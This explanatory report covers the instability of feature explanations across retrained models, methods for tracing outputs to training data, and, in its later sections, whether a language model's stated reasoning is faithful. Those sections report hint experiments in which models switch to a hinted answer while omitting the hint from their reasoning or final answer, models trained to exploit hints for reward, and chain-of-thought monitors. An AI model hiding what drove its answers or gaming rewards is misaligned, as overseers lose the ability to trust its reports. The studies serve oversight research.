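Both models output 0.80 for the refused applicant. With the original single-person baseline, her Shapley values are 0.30 for income and 0.40 for debt under model A, and 0.40 for income and 0.30 for debt under model B. The main reason for her refusal therefore depends on which model the lender happened to train.

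Counterfactual explanations have the same weakness. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) notes that advice based on one model may become invalid when another replaces it. The lender might tell the applicant that she would have been approved with an adequate income. If the next version of the model scores adequate income with high debt at 0.55, she could find a better job and be refused again.

### Why no ranking fits every model

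*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, argues that no ranking of correlated features can have three desirable properties at once. It mainly concerns global rankings, which order features by the average size of their attributions over many inputs, but the argument also applies to the two loan models.

In their terms, a ranking is *faithful* to a model if it follows the order of that model's attributions. It is *stable* if it is the same for every model that training might produce, and *complete* if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties. (This is a different completeness from the requirement that attributions sum to a total.) The proof takes four steps:

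1. Assume that training can produce one model in which debt has the larger attribution and another in which income does, as with A and B.
2. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say debt.
3. A stable ranking has to put debt first for model B as well.
4. But income has the larger attribution in model B, so the ranking is not faithful to it.

Caraker and colleagues checked this proof with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. The check confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumption in step 1, but not that the assumption holds for any particular lender. Correlation alone does not guarantee that it holds. In 32,581 loans from Lending Club, a US lending platform, they found three groups of correlated features but no unstable rankings, because one feature in each group was clearly more important than the others. Rankings become unstable only when features are both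 strongly correlated and similarly important, so the paper's headline claim, which mentions only correlation, is too broad.

Several of its other results rest on additional axioms. For gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, the paper derives a formula for how much more heavily a model relies on one of two correlated features than on the other. The first tree uses one feature and captures most of the information they share, which leaves less for the other. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts a ratio of about 5.3, but the measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. Caraker's team treats such formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions. Lean also verified derivations from these axioms, but this does not show that the axioms hold for real models.

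To measure how often rankings are unstable, the team trained 20 gradient-boosting models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if any pair of correlated features changed order in more than 10% of the models. By this measure 52 datasets, or 68%, were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

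A single unstable pair of features is enough for a dataset to count as unstable, even if the dataset has hundreds of features and the pair is unimportant. The survey therefore does not show that the most important feature changes in 68% of datasets, although the paper's introduction suggests this. Benchmark datasets may also differ from those that lenders use. On the other hand, 20 models are too few to detect every unstable pair near the 10% threshold, so the survey probably missed some.

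Retraining a model can change its explanations much more than sampling noise does. On a breast cancer dataset, 11% of feature pairs changed order often enough to count as unstable across 20 explanations of one neural network, each computed with different background samples. Across 20 separately trained networks, the figure was 87%. In a simulation of loan refusals with five correlated income features, 43% of refused applicants got a different main reason depending on which of 25 models was used. The features were correlated by design, so the figure is not an estimate for real lenders, but it shows that the choice of model could change the reasons in the notices US lenders send to refused applicants.

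### Averaging over models

The proposed remedy, called DASH, gives up completeness. The lender trains *M* models with different seeds, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP value in every model, and averages the results. For each pair of features it then calculates

*Z = |average difference between the two| / (standard deviation of the difference / √M)*

If *Z* is below 1.96, the lender reports a tie. For instance, averaging over models A and B would give the refused applicant 0.35 for both income and debt.

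Training 25 models takes about 25 times as much computation as training one. In one simulation, using 25 models reduced changes of order among correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%. Close cases need more models. In the breast cancer data, two measures of tumour size still changed places 30% of the time with averages of 25 models. The paper reports no changes with 50, but the experiment had only 50 models, so the averages being compared may all have used the same ones. The paper's own formula requires about 120 models to reduce the rate for this pair to 5%.

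A more serious problem for anyone contesting a decision is that the average describes the models the lender might have trained, when only one of them refused the applicant. For debugging the deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting its own SHAP values with a warning about instability, but they call the averaged ranking a defensible explanation for notices of refusal. Using the average in a notice is hard to accept, because the notice concerns one model's decision, and that model may have relied much more on one of the tied features. The average is better suited to general claims, such as which factors tend to predict default.

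The lender could instead deploy several models as one and explain their combined output. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) finds that explanations of such combinations agree more closely than explanations of single models. The explanation then concerns the system that made the decision, but the lender has to run every model for each application. However, *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that a change that would reverse the combined decision may not reverse every model's decision.

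Disagreement between models can also be useful to an applicant. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* treats it as grounds for contesting a decision and uses it to calculate a minimum probability that the decision is wrong. Suppose 70% of the equally good models would refuse her and 30% would accept her. Whichever decision is right, at least 30% of the models are wrong about her. A model picked at random from the set therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong, which an explanation of the deployed model alone could not show.

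### When explanations drift

An organisation that monitors its explanations over time will eventually see them shift. Suppose the lender's baseline is last month's applicants with adequate incomes, and a recession raises the share of them with high debt from 10% to 30%. For someone with a low income and high debt, the Shapley value for income rises from 0.31 to 0.33, while the value for debt falls from 0.36 to 0.28. The main reason for refusal switches from debt to income, although the model is the same. A manager who saw only a monthly chart of the explanations might conclude that somebody had changed the model.

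To find the cause of a shift between spring and autumn, the lender can change one thing at a time:

1. It reruns the spring explanation with the spring model, application, baseline and settings. If the result differs from the stored one, the cause is sampling noise or a change in the explanation software.
2. It repeats the calculation with the autumn baseline. Any further change comes from the comparison data.
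3. It goes back to the spring baseline and substitutes the autumn model. Any change now comes from the model.

If the shift is in a monthly summary, the lender should also run the spring model and baseline on the autumn applications, since different people may have applied. The separate effects may not add up to the whole shift. The lender can make all of these comparisons only if it has kept the old model, the baseline, the settings and the code that prepared the inputs.

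Without the original method, settings and model version, an explanation the lender computes today is not evidence about last year's refusal, even if the score is the same. If model B has since replaced model A, the applicant still scores 0.80, but the module now gives income as the main reason instead of debt.

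## Can an output be traced back to the training data?

A development record can show that the lender trained its model on loans from a recession, but not that those loans produced the refused applicant's 0.80. Feature attributions cannot show this either, because they change only the input and leave the trained model fixed. Hohensinner and colleagues note that a language model's learned values do not link back to its training data by default, so no one can read the answer directly from a large model. Training-data attribution tries to provide this link by estimating how much particular training examples contributed to an output.

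### Retraining without the example

The ideal test is to train the model again without the example and compare:

*effect of z = output after training on all the data − output after training on everything except z*

This is leave-one-out retraining, and it works the same way for a group of examples. If the lender retrains without the recession loans and the applicant's score drops to 0.45, those loans made the difference between refusal and acceptance. A model with two inputs trains in seconds, so the lender can run the test.

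Testing how each training document affects a large language model's output would take too much computation to be practical. OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 3.2 billion documents, so testing each one separately would take 3.2 billion training runs. Computing exact Shapley values for training examples would require testing every combination of them, which is infeasible even for tiny datasets.

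Retraining also involves chance, because the starting values and the order of the examples are usually random. If the applicant's score varies between 0.76 and 0.84 from run to run, a fall from 0.80 to 0.79 after the lender removes one loan cannot be attributed to that loan. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) distinguish how the training procedure responds to a change in the data, which can be measured by averaging over many runs, from how one specific model would have turned out, which requires fixing everything random. A dispute concerns one specific model, so the lender should fix the randomness, which it can do only if it recorded the starting values and the order of the data.

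### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the result of leaving out an example without retraining. Training adjusts a model's learned values to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is. Write *g(z)* for the gradient of the loss on example *z*, meaning the rate at which that loss changes as each learned value changes slightly. The Hessian, *H*, describes how the gradients themselves change. With *n* training examples, removing *z* changes the loss on the output by about

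*(1/n) × g(output) · H⁻¹ g(z)*

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists of numbers and adds the results. A positive value means that removing *z* would make the output less likely.

The estimate can be accurate, as a very simple model shows. Suppose the score for borrowers with low income and high debt is the share of them in the training data who failed to repay, and eight out of ten failed. If the loss is half the squared error, *H* is 1 and the gradient for a loan is the score minus the outcome (1 for failure, 0 for repayment). The estimated change in the score from removing one failed loan is therefore (0.80 − 1)/10 = −0.02. Retraining without that loan gives a score of 7/9, or about 0.78, a change of about −0.022.

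Suppose seven of the eight failed loans date from the recession. Adding up their seven estimates gives a change of −0.14 and a score of 0.66, which is still a refusal. Retraining on the remaining three loans, of which one failed, gives 0.33, and the lender would have accepted her. Each estimate assumes that the other nine loans are still in the data, so the error grows as more loans are removed.

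Unlike neural networks, this model also meets the method's assumptions. Koh and Liang's derivation requires a strictly convex loss, shaped like a single bowl, and training that has reached the bottom. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, their predictions closely matched the results of retraining without each of 500 images in turn. A neural network's loss has many dips, and training often stops before it reaches the bottom of one. For a model with 7 billion learned values, the Hessian would also have 49 billion billion entries, so every method for large models has to approximate it.

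### TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the Hessian by asking a different question. Each time training used the example, how much did the loss on this output fall? Added up over all examples, these falls equal the total fall in loss during training, much as the attributions of integrated gradients add up to the difference in output. (Mukund Sundararajan worked on both methods.)

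When training uses example *z*, it moves the learned values by the learning rate *η* times *g(z)*, in the direction that lowers the loss on *z*. That step lowers the loss on the output by approximately *η × g(z) · g(output)*. Tracing every step would mean repeating the whole training run, so the practical version uses checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way:

*TracIn(z, output) = Σ ηᵢ × [g(z) · g(output)], with both gradients computed at checkpoint i*

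Suppose the lender has two checkpoints of a neural network, with a learning rate of 0.1 at both, and the dot products for one old loan are 4 and −0.5. The loan's score is 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.35. If the lender computes the loss as though refusal were the right answer, the positive total means the loan pushed the model towards refusing the applicant, mostly at the earlier checkpoint. The 0.35 is an amount of loss, not a share of her score, and it does not show whether she would have been accepted without that loan.

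The theory assumes training on one example at a time with plain gradient descent, which the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. Garima and colleagues extend the formula to batches by dividing each fall in loss among the batch's members. In a digit classifier, their step-by-step estimates had a correlation of 0.978 with the real changes in loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the checkpoints add a further approximation, which may make the estimates less accurate.

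TracIn and leave-one-out retraining can disagree without either being wrong. If the training data contains forty nearly identical loans, removing one will probably change nothing, because the model can learn the same thing from the other thirty-nine. TracIn can still give all forty a positive score. It can also score a loan that was never in the training data, since the formula only needs the loan's gradient. A high score therefore does not prove that an example was used in training, and that proof has to come from the development record.

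### Matching the text

For text there is a quicker approach, which is to search the training data for the words of the output. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, do this for three of the OLMo models. Their system works in five steps:

1. Find the longest passages of the response that occur word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the passages that are long and contain unusual words, about one for every twenty tokens of the response.
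3. Fetch up to ten documents containing each passage.
4. Merge overlapping passages, and merge extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores shared words, against the prompt and the response.

The search is fast because it uses an index that sorts the training text alphabetically from every starting point. Finding the passages and fetching the documents took 4.46 seconds on average in a collection of 4.6 trillion tokens. In one example, OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and a user can open a web page from the training data that contains the same words.

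A match shows that the passage was in the training data, which an influence score cannot show. But Liu and colleagues say that nobody should interpret the matching documents as the cause of the output. The model may have learned the fact from many other pages that worded it differently.

The lack of a match is weak evidence too. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, so the search finds only short fragments that many programs share, and the true source no longer ranks first. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method on a measure of ranking quality.

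### Checking the estimates against retraining

The usual check on training-data attribution is the linear datamodeling score. Testers draw many random subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and record each model's loss on the output. They add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset and check whether ranking the subsets by these totals gives the same order as ranking them by loss. A score of 1 means the orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

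Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four methods this way in their paper on *Bergson*, an open-source library for data attribution. They used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with further training on Wikipedia text. The comparison involved 400 retrained models and 50 test passages.

| Method | What it uses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The entire training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints, with an approximate Hessian at each | 0.387 |
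| EK-FAC | One checkpoint, with an approximate Hessian | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | One checkpoint, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, works backwards through every training step to compute each example's exact influence on one specific model. They report that it scored 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a larger language model, when they removed a random 1% of its instruction-tuning data. Two established methods, EK-FAC and TRAK, did no better than guessing in that test. Their predictions were also of the wrong order of magnitude, which the score doesn't reflect because it compares only rankings.

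These results show that a trained network's response to its data can be predicted, but the estimates that need less computation mostly fail to predict it. MAGIC is accurate, but each output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. That may be acceptable for one disputed mortgage recommendation, but hardly for every answer the bank's assistant gives. MAGIC also becomes less accurate as more data is removed, for the same reason that the simple estimate failed on the seven recession loans.

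When the randomness in training is not fixed, low scores partly reflect the test rather than the method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much of the variation between retrained models comes from chance. For a small image classifier, chance contributed 3.43 times as much variance as the choice of data. By their formula, even a perfect method would reach a correlation of only about 0.48 if testers trained one model per subset, and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2 the ratio was 0.39, so chance lowers the highest possible correlation much less. Their correction for chance needs as few as two models per subset, and it matched the accuracy of the usual five with two to five times fewer retrainings. The largest model they tested was GPT-2.

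An investigator usually wants to know whether the top-ranked examples mattered, and tests on random subsets show this only indirectly. Quirke and colleagues checked it on a 7-billion-parameter model they had further trained on biosecurity texts. They removed the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked as most influential and retrained the model. The loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after they removed random tokens. This is good evidence from a large model, but it concerns a whole test rather than a single answer. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports retraining from scratch to check individual outputs, but only four.

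### Planted facts

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies one reason for the poor results. Yu's team taught invented facts to Qwen3.5-4B, an openly available language model. One such fact was that a made-up function always returns a certain value. The model could only have learned each fact from the documents stating it, so the team could count how many of those documents each attribution method ranked at the top.

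When one document stated each fact, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With fifty documents per fact, it found fewer than 10%, and EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Irrelevant documents worded like the question reduced the share TRAK found to nearly zero. BM25, which only matches words, beat most of the gradient methods, though the invented names made matching easy.

The standard loss was largely at fault. Its gradient for a token shrinks in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. Once the model predicts a fact with 99% confidence, the words it learned the fact from carry a hundredth of the weight they otherwise would, and the rest of the document outweighs them. Yu and colleagues switched to a loss without this factor and averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document. In one setting, the share of correct documents that a simple gradient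 method found rose from 1% to 100%.

On another benchmark, they removed the top-ranked documents and retrained. At the largest removal, the new loss increased the drop in factual accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and both changes together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. The new rankings evidently included more of the documents that mattered, so a low score under the older formula is poor evidence that a document had no effect. All the planted answers were a single token long, so the results may not apply to longer outputs such as a paragraph of mortgage advice.

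### Groups and training stages

Most of these methods score examples one by one and assume that the effect of a group is the sum of the individual effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a case where this assumption fails completely. An output appears only if the training data includes at least one of document sets 1 and 2 and at least one of sets 3 and 4. Removing any one set changes nothing, so every leave-one-out effect is zero, but removing sets 1 and 2 together makes the output disappear. An investigator who suspects a group of examples should therefore remove the whole group and retrain, if that is affordable.

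Language models are also harder to trace because they are trained in several stages. The bank's supplier trained its model on a huge general dataset and probably refined it several times before the bank added its customer-service transcripts. MAGIC and SOURCE need checkpoints saved during training, but companies that release a model usually publish only the final version. Quirke and colleagues conclude that, for such models, these methods can cover only the training that users do themselves. Even with full access, MAGIC requires training in which small changes to the data have smooth effects. Ilyas and Engstrom work around this by starting the analysis a few hundred steps into training, which leaves out all the data used before then.

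The bank could therefore estimate which of its own transcripts encouraged the unsuitable recommendation. If none scored highly, the supplier's data might be responsible, or the estimate might have missed the cause. None of the retraining tests above covers more than one stage of training, so there is little evidence on how well any method would work across every stage.

### FG-Trac

A development record could include influence scores as well as lists of data. FG-Trac, the system that Chen and colleagues built to record contribution scores during training, keeps five logs:

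- a user mapping log, which replaces each person's identifier with its SHA-256 hash
- a training role log, which shows whether a record served for training, validation or testing
- an optional attention log, which shows how heavily the model weighted each kind of data, such as brain scans and personal details
- a contribution log, with TracIn scores between pairs of examples
- an action log of times, costs, model versions and training events

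The software combines the entries in a Merkle tree and periodically publishes the root hash on a blockchain, a shared ledger that the operator cannot secretly rewrite. The operator keeps the entries themselves. When an authorised person submits an identifier, FG-Trac retrieves the matching entries, recomputes the root, and releases the entries only if the recomputed root matches the published one.

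Chen's team tried this on a small image classifier and on a model that predicts autism or ADHD from brain scans and personal details. Each pair of figures gives the result without and with FG-Trac.

| | Images | Autism | ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 60,000 | 871 | 582 |
| Accuracy | 76.4% / 76.2% | 82.0% / 82.0% | 82.4% / 82.7% |
| Seconds per pass through the data | 9.31 / 9.47 | 0.53 / 1.31 | 0.28 / 0.83 |
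| Peak memory (MB) | 1,655 / 1,712 | 1,587 / 1,716 | 1,585 / 1,712 |
| Size of the logs | 1.2 GB | 1.1 GB | 0.5 GB |

Logging hardly affected accuracy or prediction time, but it made training on the medical data two and a half to three times slower. The recomputed roots matched the published ones in every run. Chen and colleagues did not test a language model, for which computing the scores would take far more computation.

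FG-Trac's scores are rough because it uses three checkpoints and only the gradients of the model's final layer, and its formula omits the learning rate. Suppose a loan has dot products of 4 and −5 at two checkpoints, and the learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.01 between them. TracIn gives 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35, while FG-Trac's formula gives 4 − 5 = −1, so a loan that supported the output appears to have opposed it. Garima and colleagues got similar results with equal weights when they searched for mislabelled images, so the omission may often be harmless, but FG-Trac's tests do not show that.

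Chen and colleagues support their scores with a picture of a deer that has a strong positive influence on other deer (8.85 to 12.14) and a weak negative influence on frogs, cats and horses (about −1.6). Any measure of similarity would probably give this pattern. The pattern also does not reliably indicate correct scores, because Koh and Liang found many training images that made the right answer less likely for a test image with the same label. Chen and colleagues report no comparison with retraining.

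The paper's claim to provide independently verifiable influence is therefore too strong. The published root protects the scores from later changes but does not make them correct. An auditor with the checkpoints and the data could repeat the calculation, but this would confirm only the arithmetic. In the paper's demonstration, a participant in the ADHD data learns that her record had a positive influence on 22 other people and a negative influence on 36, with a net score of 7486.968. She cannot tell from this whether anyone's prediction would have been different without her record.

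The event logs are more trustworthy than the influence scores because they record what the software did, whereas the scores are estimates. If a borrower withdrew her consent in March and the log shows that the lender trained on her record in April, she has strong evidence against the lender without an influence score. A log with no April entry would be much weaker evidence for the lender, because FG-Trac does not protect against an operator who bypasses the logging.

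## Can a language model's stated reasoning or internal computation serve as a trace?

Even if the bank could rule out its own transcripts, it would still have to find out what in the customer's prompt led to the mortgage recommendation. The attribution methods that work for the lender's table are poorly suited to this.

### Attribution over long texts

The mortgage prompt, including its instructions and retrieved documents, might be 2,000 tokens long. If every token counts as a feature, a Shapley estimate based on 1,000 random orders takes about two million runs of the model. The bank could treat whole sentences as features instead, but then the explanation could not isolate the effect of a single word, such as the customer's age.

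The output is harder to handle than the input. The lender's model returns one score, so the module divides up only one number. The assistant's answer might be 300 tokens long, and each token has its own probability, so a full attribution from prompt to answer would contain 600,000 numbers. Later tokens also depend on earlier ones. After "an interest-only", the next word is almost certain to be "mortgage", and a correct attribution for "mortgage" would point mainly to the assistant's own previous words.

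An agent may search a product catalogue, write a plan and call a calculator before it answers, so a bad answer may result from a search query several steps earlier. An attribution for the last step can show at most that the answer depended on the search results, not why the agent searched for those products.

### Logs, stated reasoning and internal computation

People use "trace" for at least three things. An agent's log lists the steps the surrounding software recorded, such as a search and the documents it returned. Stated reasoning, also called chain of thought, is text the model writes before or after its answer as its reasons. Internal computation is the arithmetic inside the network that turns a prompt into probabilities for the next token.

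A log shows which steps took place but not what caused what. Hu and colleagues suggest approximating causes by replaying a run with one component changed or removed. Stated reasoning is much easier to read and looks like an explanation, but the model generates it token by token, as it does the answer, and nothing in that process guarantees that the stated reasons are the ones that led to the answer. The internal computation did produce the output, but it consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read directly.

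### The hint experiment

Researchers test stated reasoning by planting a reason, much as they do for feature attributions:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. They keep the cases in which the answer changes to C.
4. They check whether the reasoning mentions the professor.

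If the hint changed the answer and the reasoning does not mention it, the reasoning has left out something the answer depended on.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. In one test, they reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and justified the choice with detailed reasoning that never mentioned the pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

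Both models predate reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. In 2025 Anthropic tested two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, by adding six kinds of hint to exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a chain's length does not show that it discloses what influenced the answer. Anthropic also examined models that had learned during training to exploit hints for reward, and their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

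Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions, 300 from the general exam benchmark MMLU and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer the hint suggested. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of these cases, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation.

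These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but they depend heavily on the judge. Young's second check used keyword rules for the clear cases and a vote among three language models for the rest.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
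| Hidden data tags contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint moves from second-lowest to highest. One reason is that a keyword rule counts any mention of the professor, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. A chain of reasoning that mentions the professor, dismisses the opinion and then reaches the same answer by a dubious argument would pass the keyword check but might fail the judge's.

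DeepSeek-R1 scores 39% in one study and 74.8% in the other. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A model's "faithfulness rate" therefore means little without a description of the hints and the judging rule.

Chance also lowers the scores. Suppose 200 answers move to the hinted option, but 20 of them would have moved on a second run without the hint, because the model was unsure. The hint didn't influence those 20 answers, so even a perfectly faithful model could score only 90%. Young compares one run with the hint to one run without it, which cannot separate answers changed by the hint from answers changed by chance.

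*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks without planted hints, so the problem is not limited to artificial prompts. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument for each. The bank could run a similar check by asking whether mortgage A costs less than mortgage B, then whether B costs less than A. If the assistant answers yes to both, at least one of its arguments must be wrong, however sensible it sounds. Reasoning models did better on these benchmarks than other models but were not entirely faithful.

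### Applying the test to the mortgage

The bank can turn its earlier age test into a hint experiment by checking how often the stated reasoning mentions age. The assistant recommended the unsuitable mortgage in 60 of 100 runs at the customer's real age of 68 and in 20 of 100 at age 40, so her age caused at least about 40 of the 60 recommendations. If the stated reasoning mentions age in only 10 of those 60, it omits age from at least about 30 recommendations that depended on it.

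The comparison between ages shows whether the model relied on age, so this calculation doesn't need a judge to decide that. It also shows that the bank should infer little from one chain of thought that doesn't mention age. A chain of thought that does mention age doesn't prove that age mattered either, because the assistant may simply be repeating facts from the prompt.

### Reasoning that does not reach the answer

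Reasoning models produce two texts, the chain of thought and the answer the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a companion paper by Young (2026), searched each text for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where the model had chosen the hinted option. Such words appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%.

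Results varied widely between models. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the thinking texts mentioned the hint, but none of the 819 answers did. For Qwen3.5-27B, the hint was mentioned in the thinking text but not in the answer in under 20% of cases.

The word search probably overstates how often the thinking tokens acknowledge a hint, because keywords such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation" can easily appear in a long chain of thought that has nothing to do with the hint. Young points out that the search can also miss paraphrased acknowledgments. But random matches could hardly explain a model that mentions the hint in none of 819 answers.

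The result gives the bank a reason to store the thinking tokens, where the supplier provides them, as well as the answer. A customer who asks the assistant for its reasons gets the answer text, which is less informative than the thinking tokens.

### The case against treating reasoning as explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that stated reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding how a model reached its output. They examined 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought and estimate that about a quarter present it as a way of interpreting the model. The share was 38% among the 42 papers on medical AI and 63% among the 27 on autonomous systems.

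Besides the hint experiments, they rely on two kinds of evidence. One is silent correction. For example, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 a few lines later to add up the sides, without mentioning the change. Following the written steps would give a different result, so the correct answer must have come from computation that the text leaves out. The other is the illogical shortcut, in which a model solving a competition maths problem writes a step that doesn't follow from the one before it but still reaches the correct solution.

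They set three conditions for faithful reasoning: the steps must be sound, the conclusion must depend on the steps, and the steps must disclose every relevant cause. The second condition can be tested directly by replacing a step with its opposite and checking whether the answer changes. If it does not, the answer did not depend on that step.

The first condition is hard to accept when a decision is disputed. If the assistant wrongly calculated that the customer could afford the repayments, and therefore recommended the mortgage, an investigator would want the reasoning to show the wrong calculation. By the standard of Barez and colleagues, that reasoning would be unfaithful because its arithmetic is unsound. It is better to separate whether reasoning is correct from whether it reports what the output depended on. The silent corrections are evidence of unfaithfulness because the answer did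 not depend on the written step, not because the step was wrong.

Their practical conclusion does not depend on this point. They recommend that people keep using chain of thought for communication, but not treat it as sufficient for interpretability without separately checking what caused the output.

### Monitoring

Stated reasoning can reveal a great deal even when it is incomplete, as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). The paper treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad. If a task is too complicated for the model to do without writing intermediate steps, those steps have to appear in the text.

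METR first replicated Anthropic's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It then replaced the multiple-choice questions with maths problems that the models had failed all ten times they tried, so a correct answer was strong evidence that the model had used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from very simple to complex, including one that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin sentence plus 4,002. For each clue, METR measured how likely the model was to work it out without writing anything down. The clues in the Anthropic tests that METR replicated were all simple enough for the models to work out without written steps.

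Where the models did need written steps, METR found only 3 possible failures in 21,272 runs. It counted a run as a failure if the reasoning neither mentioned the clue nor included the main steps of solving it, which is a looser standard than Anthropic's. In one of METR's examples, the reasoning attributes the numbers in the clue to a dream but still passes because it includes the steps of adding them up correctly. By the stricter standard of mentioning the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

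METR also built a detector, a language model that read the problem and the other model's reasoning, but not the clue, and judged whether that model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that did not. Most of the runs it flags can still be false alarms when the behaviour is rare. If 100 out of 10,000 conversations involved a clue, the detector would catch 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others.

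METR's prompt may also have led the models to mention the clues more often than they otherwise would. The models usually ignored the clues until METR wrote what it calls a "rather unnatural" prompt to make them comply.

The argument works best for elaborate behaviour, such as planning sabotage over many steps. It is weaker for the mortgage customer, because an age such as 68 can affect a model's recommendation without any written steps. METR's detector also did well on simple clues, but it had an advantage because a correct answer to a hard maths problem looks suspicious without a proper derivation. A plausible case for a mortgage, by contrast, is easy to write without mentioning age.

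Monitorability, or how well an observer can detect a behaviour from a model's stated reasoning, can also change between versions. In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability had decreased in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. METR's figures come from models released by mid-2025, so an organisation that relies on reading the reasoning needs to repeat the test for each new version it adopts.

### Attribution graphs

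Another approach is to examine the model's internal computation. An individual neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains very little. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller program that learns to rewrite the activity at one point in the network as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at any time. These features are patterns inside the model, unlike the input features of a loan application. Many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it".

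In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for connecting such features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes it, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model then in commercial use. In the latter paper's example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

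1. The team trains a cross-layer transcoder. Where a sparse autoencoder rewrites activity at one point, a transcoder imitates a calculation, here the one that the neurons in each layer perform. Training reduces the sum of two quantities, the squared error of the imitation and a penalty for using many features at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. To label a feature, people look at texts on which it is active. If these are all about Texas, they call it "Texas".
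3. For one prompt, the team swaps the neurons for the features. The imitation is never exact, so they add "error nodes", which make up the difference but have no readable meaning. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how the model moves information between words, at the values they had in the original run.
4. The software calculates how much each active feature adds to each later feature and to the output token. The amount is the activity of the first feature times the weight of the connection.
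5. It removes the parts that matter least to the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.
6. People group related features by hand and draw the result as a diagram.

Step 4 multiplies each feature's activity by the strength of its connection, then adds the results. Suppose "Texas" has an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.6 to "say Austin", while "say a capital" has an activity of 1 and a connection of 0.5. They contribute 1.2 and 0.5, so "say Austin" receives 1.7. As with Shapley values, the contributions always add up to the total, so the sum can't be used to check the explanation. The error nodes and fixed attention guarantee that the replacement model gives the original model's output for this prompt, even if it computes that output differently.

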